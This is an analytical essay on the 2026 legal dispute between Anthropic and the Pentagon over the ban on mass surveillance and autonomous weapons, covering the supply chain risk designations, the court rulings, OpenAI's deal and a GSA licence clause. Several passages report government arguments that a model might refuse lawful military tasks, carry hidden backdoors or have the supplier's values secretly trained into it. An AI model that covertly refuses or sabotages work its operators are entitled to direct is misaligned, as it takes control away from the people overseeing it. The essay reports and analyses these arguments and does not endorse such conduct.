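The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser too. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. But the policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

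These two bans existed only in the contract. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, so to change its behavior Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon would test before anyone used it. In effect, the Pentagon controlled the deployment. Anthropic had relaxed many of its usual limits for the Pentagon and could restore them only if it agreed to new terms or accepted a new model.

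The arrangement caused little friction for about two years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The government's lawyers later cited one problem from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

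### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The order was part of the same AI strategy that created the Pentagon's barrier-removal board.

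Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

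Neither reason had to be permanent. Better test results could have resolved the first, and a new law could have resolved the second. The two sides could have written the bans to end once an outside body decided that those conditions had been met. The Pentagon would still have had to accept the limits until then, but it would have had a way to get them lifted.

The negotiators discussed exceptions. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He later called this a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions, while Judge Lin described it as an offer to permit exceptions.

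Both descriptions are partly true. An exception that requires a phone call to a company is little use to an officer with minutes to decide, and it does put the company in the chain of decisions. The EU allows urgent facial recognition to be authorised afterwards, and a similar rule would have been quicker. But the later review needs a reviewer who can see what happened. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the reviewer would have had to be someone inside the government, such as the department's inspector general.

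Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

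The two threats were hard to reconcile because one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that the government could not do without it. Using the Defense Production Act would have been a new kind of relaxation, with the government forcing a company to remove its safeguard. It is unclear whether the government can use the act to make a company sell a product on terms the company has never offered. The government did not test this because it chose the designation instead.

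### The February and March actions

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that the technology could not safely handle some uses. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products at once, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

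The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That day, Michael was still trading draft contract terms with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The phase-out period shows how dependent the Pentagon already was. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out in March that the department was calling Claude a danger while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department could reply that removing a tool overnight during military operations is also dangerous. That danger also arises when a supplier withdraws a tool, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company.

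The effects spread beyond the Pentagon. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026. A supplier with less money might have given up the two bans before a court could rule.

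### A court declines to intervene during a war

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges to designations under the two laws go to different courts. A district court in California could hear the challenge to the first designation, made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Challenges to the second, made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

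The two courts initially ruled in opposite ways. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the department obtained AI during "an active military conflict". The panel consisted of Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Henderson later sided with Anthropic.

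Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said humans made the final decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the court's order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

The order was not a final ruling, but a supplier that loses access to government work for six months during a war may never regain it. By September the department would have had time to replace Claude, whatever the judges decided. Courts often defer to the military in wartime, so a use limit that depends on a court for enforcement is weakest then. If anything, Anthropic's claim of financial harm made it easier for the judges to refuse. People the two bans were meant to protect, such as Americans who might be surveilled, were not parties to the case.

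Meanwhile, the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which the company had announced on 7 April for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei then met senior White House officials to discuss working together. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the model.

### The California ruling

Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems when there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" them. On 27 August Judge Lin held that Hegseth had used the section unlawfully. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she read the law to mean that a company does not become an adversary by openly enforcing contract restrictions in good faith.

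She also found little factual support for the designation. The main evidence was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that hidden "backdoors" could exist, and that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. The government did not answer evidence that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model and that such a model stays fixed. It eventually dropped the backdoor claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

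The remaining argument was that the department could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust was mostly a response to the company's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The two bans had been in place throughout Anthropic's work for the department, and nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael complained in his memorandum of its hostility in the press.

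The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. This was harder to believe because the government also argued in its briefs that Anthropic could secretly train its moral views into a model before delivery, whatever the contract allowed. As Lin pointed out, this meant that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the term.

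Lin also found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and that the department had broken the law's procedures. The record did not show that the department had considered less drastic measures. She rejected the company's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The ruling did more to protect Anthropic's business than its use limits. Everyone agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Lin had stated in the earlier injunction that the department did not have to use Claude. A supplier that wins such a case keeps the right to refuse and criticise the government, but the government can still get the capability elsewhere.

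### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, joined by Rao, based the decision on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). This law covers a wider range of conduct than section 3252 because it applies to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use.

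Katsas held that training a model to refuse tasks manipulates how it works. The law does not require a bad motive, so what he called Anthropic's "noble intentions" did not matter. He pointed to Anthropic's account of how it builds restrictions into Claude, and to times when those restrictions had stopped government users from completing a task. Since Anthropic could turn a contractual limit into a trained one, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

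The majority also relied on a dispute over an overseas operation. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic put in the record identified it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive, speaking with another contractor, had questioned Claude's role in the operation. Nothing in the California record indicates that Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designations that the company had no objection. The majority considered the uncertainty enough to justify concern about future operations.

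Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with a model the Pentagon already had, while the D.C. Circuit gave weight to what the company could put into the next one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim about deployed models by then, and the court found training and possible updates sufficient.

The risk from future models is real because the Pentagon's tests of each new model cannot cover every situation a war might produce. A model trained to avoid autonomous killing could hesitate in an untested case. However, every AI company trains its models, so this risk alone does not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. The department answers that Anthropic was the supplier that insisted on limits beyond the law. That is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, but weaker evidence that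 Anthropic would secretly break a signed contract.

Katsas also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. He held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. In his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had passed FASCSA to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority's reading gave contractors a choice between accepting the secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat". The law requires the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But if judges defer to those findings, the requirement does little to limit a secretary who wants to use the law as a bargaining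 tool.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |
| Effect | Court set the designation aside | Exclusion stays in force |

The first ruling has limited value for Pentagon work because the second designation survived. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating the exclusion as an active requirement. After Lin's decision, Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) warned in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that the ruling left one designation in place.

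On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November.

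Congress may also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an observer's account of the July hearing in California, mentions wording in a defence bill that would stop the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. If Congress amended only section 3252, though, a secretary could still do so under FASCSA.

### Should a supplier set the limits?

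The Pentagon's best argument against use limits is that they could make military systems less predictable and give a private company too much authority. A base under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and its commander needs to know beforehand what every part of the defence will do. Terms like "mass surveillance" are vague, and a company's lawyers may interpret them differently from the department's. Voters can remove a president and press Congress to change the law, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential tools keeping control over lawful military uses.

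Anthropic's best argument is that a model's maker knows a lot about how the model fails. An engine manufacturer does not take command of the air force by refusing to certify its engine for a certain altitude. A use can also be lawful but unsafe, particularly when legislators have not considered the technology. And a company cannot really decline if it must sell for every lawful purpose or be excluded from unrelated business.

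The argument from democracy is strongest when an elected legislature has decided the question. But much of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department wrote, can rewrite and can waive in an emergency. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" therefore lets the department partly decide what the limit means. This gives a supplier less protection than it seems to, because a use that needed senior approval in January may not need it in June.

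Anthropic's engine analogy also has a limit. The company objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, but it objected to mass surveillance partly on grounds of how a democracy should treat its citizens, where a software company has no special expertise. Congress would be the better body to decide that question. Until it does, a supplier that declines the work leaves the government free to find another. This seems a modest power for a company to have, as long as it gives the customer enough notice to replace the tool safely.

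The refusal also did little to prevent the uses that Anthropic feared, since Hegseth had other suppliers. Israel's Unit 8200 had likewise moved its recordings before Microsoft cut off its services. One company's use limit mostly controls what that company takes part in, unless its rivals adopt the same limit or the law requires it.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said that, under its own limits, the department would not use OpenAI's models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social scoring.

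OpenAI relied heavily on cloud delivery and on control of its own safeguards. It says it also keeps cleared employees involved and does not install models on devices in the field, where a weapon could use them without a connection. OpenAI says these measures let it check that the department respects the limits, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

Cloud delivery alone is not enough to enforce use limits, because Claude Gov also reached the Pentagon through cloud providers. The difference is who operates the safeguards. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it can update the software that checks requests and withhold the service, so its limits do not depend only on the customer's promise. OpenAI probably sees less on a classified network than on its public service, and outsiders cannot check how much less.

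This weakens the case that the Pentagon was mainly concerned about interruption of service. OpenAI appears to have kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov, and the department accepted that. But OpenAI had conceded the principle that the law sets the limits on use, so its safeguards would, at least in theory, block little that the department considered itself entitled to do.

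OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require human control in every case. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. This does not add a ban that the 2023 version of the directive lacked.

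After criticism from users and employees, OpenAI amended the agreement within days. The new wording bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. It also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless the parties change the contract again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement.

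The surveillance amendment goes further than a promise to obey the law, because American agencies have bought data they might otherwise need a warrant to collect. However, the word "intentional" could still allow the models to collect Americans' data while analysing something else, which was one of Anthropic's concerns. The exclusion of intelligence agencies is easier to check, because ending it requires a new signed contract. OpenAI could still sign one under pressure in a crisis, and the public might not hear of it if it were classified.

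In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He was competing with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his judgment was hardly neutral. Still, the agreement's value depends on whether OpenAI would block a request that the department insisted was lawful, and there is no public case of it doing so.

### The irrevocable licence

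The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use. In March 2026, about a week after the president's order against Anthropic, it published a draft contract clause for civilian purchases of AI systems. The clause would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use a system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies.

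The effect of an irrevocable licence would have depended on where the model ran. A company hosting a model could still have switched it off, although it would have broken the contract and might have owed damages. A company that had delivered a model to the government's own systems would have lost its only remaining control, the legal right to withdraw permission to use it. Claude Gov was close to the second case. The licence would not have obliged a company to supply its next model, so over a year or two a supplier could still have used the government's need for upgrades as leverage.

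Israel's Project Nimbus contract reportedly included terms meant to guarantee access in much the same way. A government has a fair reason to want this, since a veterans' hospital should not lose a working system because a supplier changes its policy. But the GSA could have met that need with a notice period and help moving to another system. An irrevocable licence would have gone much further by preventing a supplier from withdrawing permission even if it discovered a dangerous flaw or found an agency misusing its model.

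The GSA's revised draft in June dropped the irrevocable licence, so suppliers could again try to negotiate a right to withdraw. But the draft is not binding, and a later version could restore the old wording. Even without the clause, an agency that wants permanent rights can download an open model such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, whose licence is irrevocable and bans no uses. The agency would give up some capability and have to run and secure the model itself.
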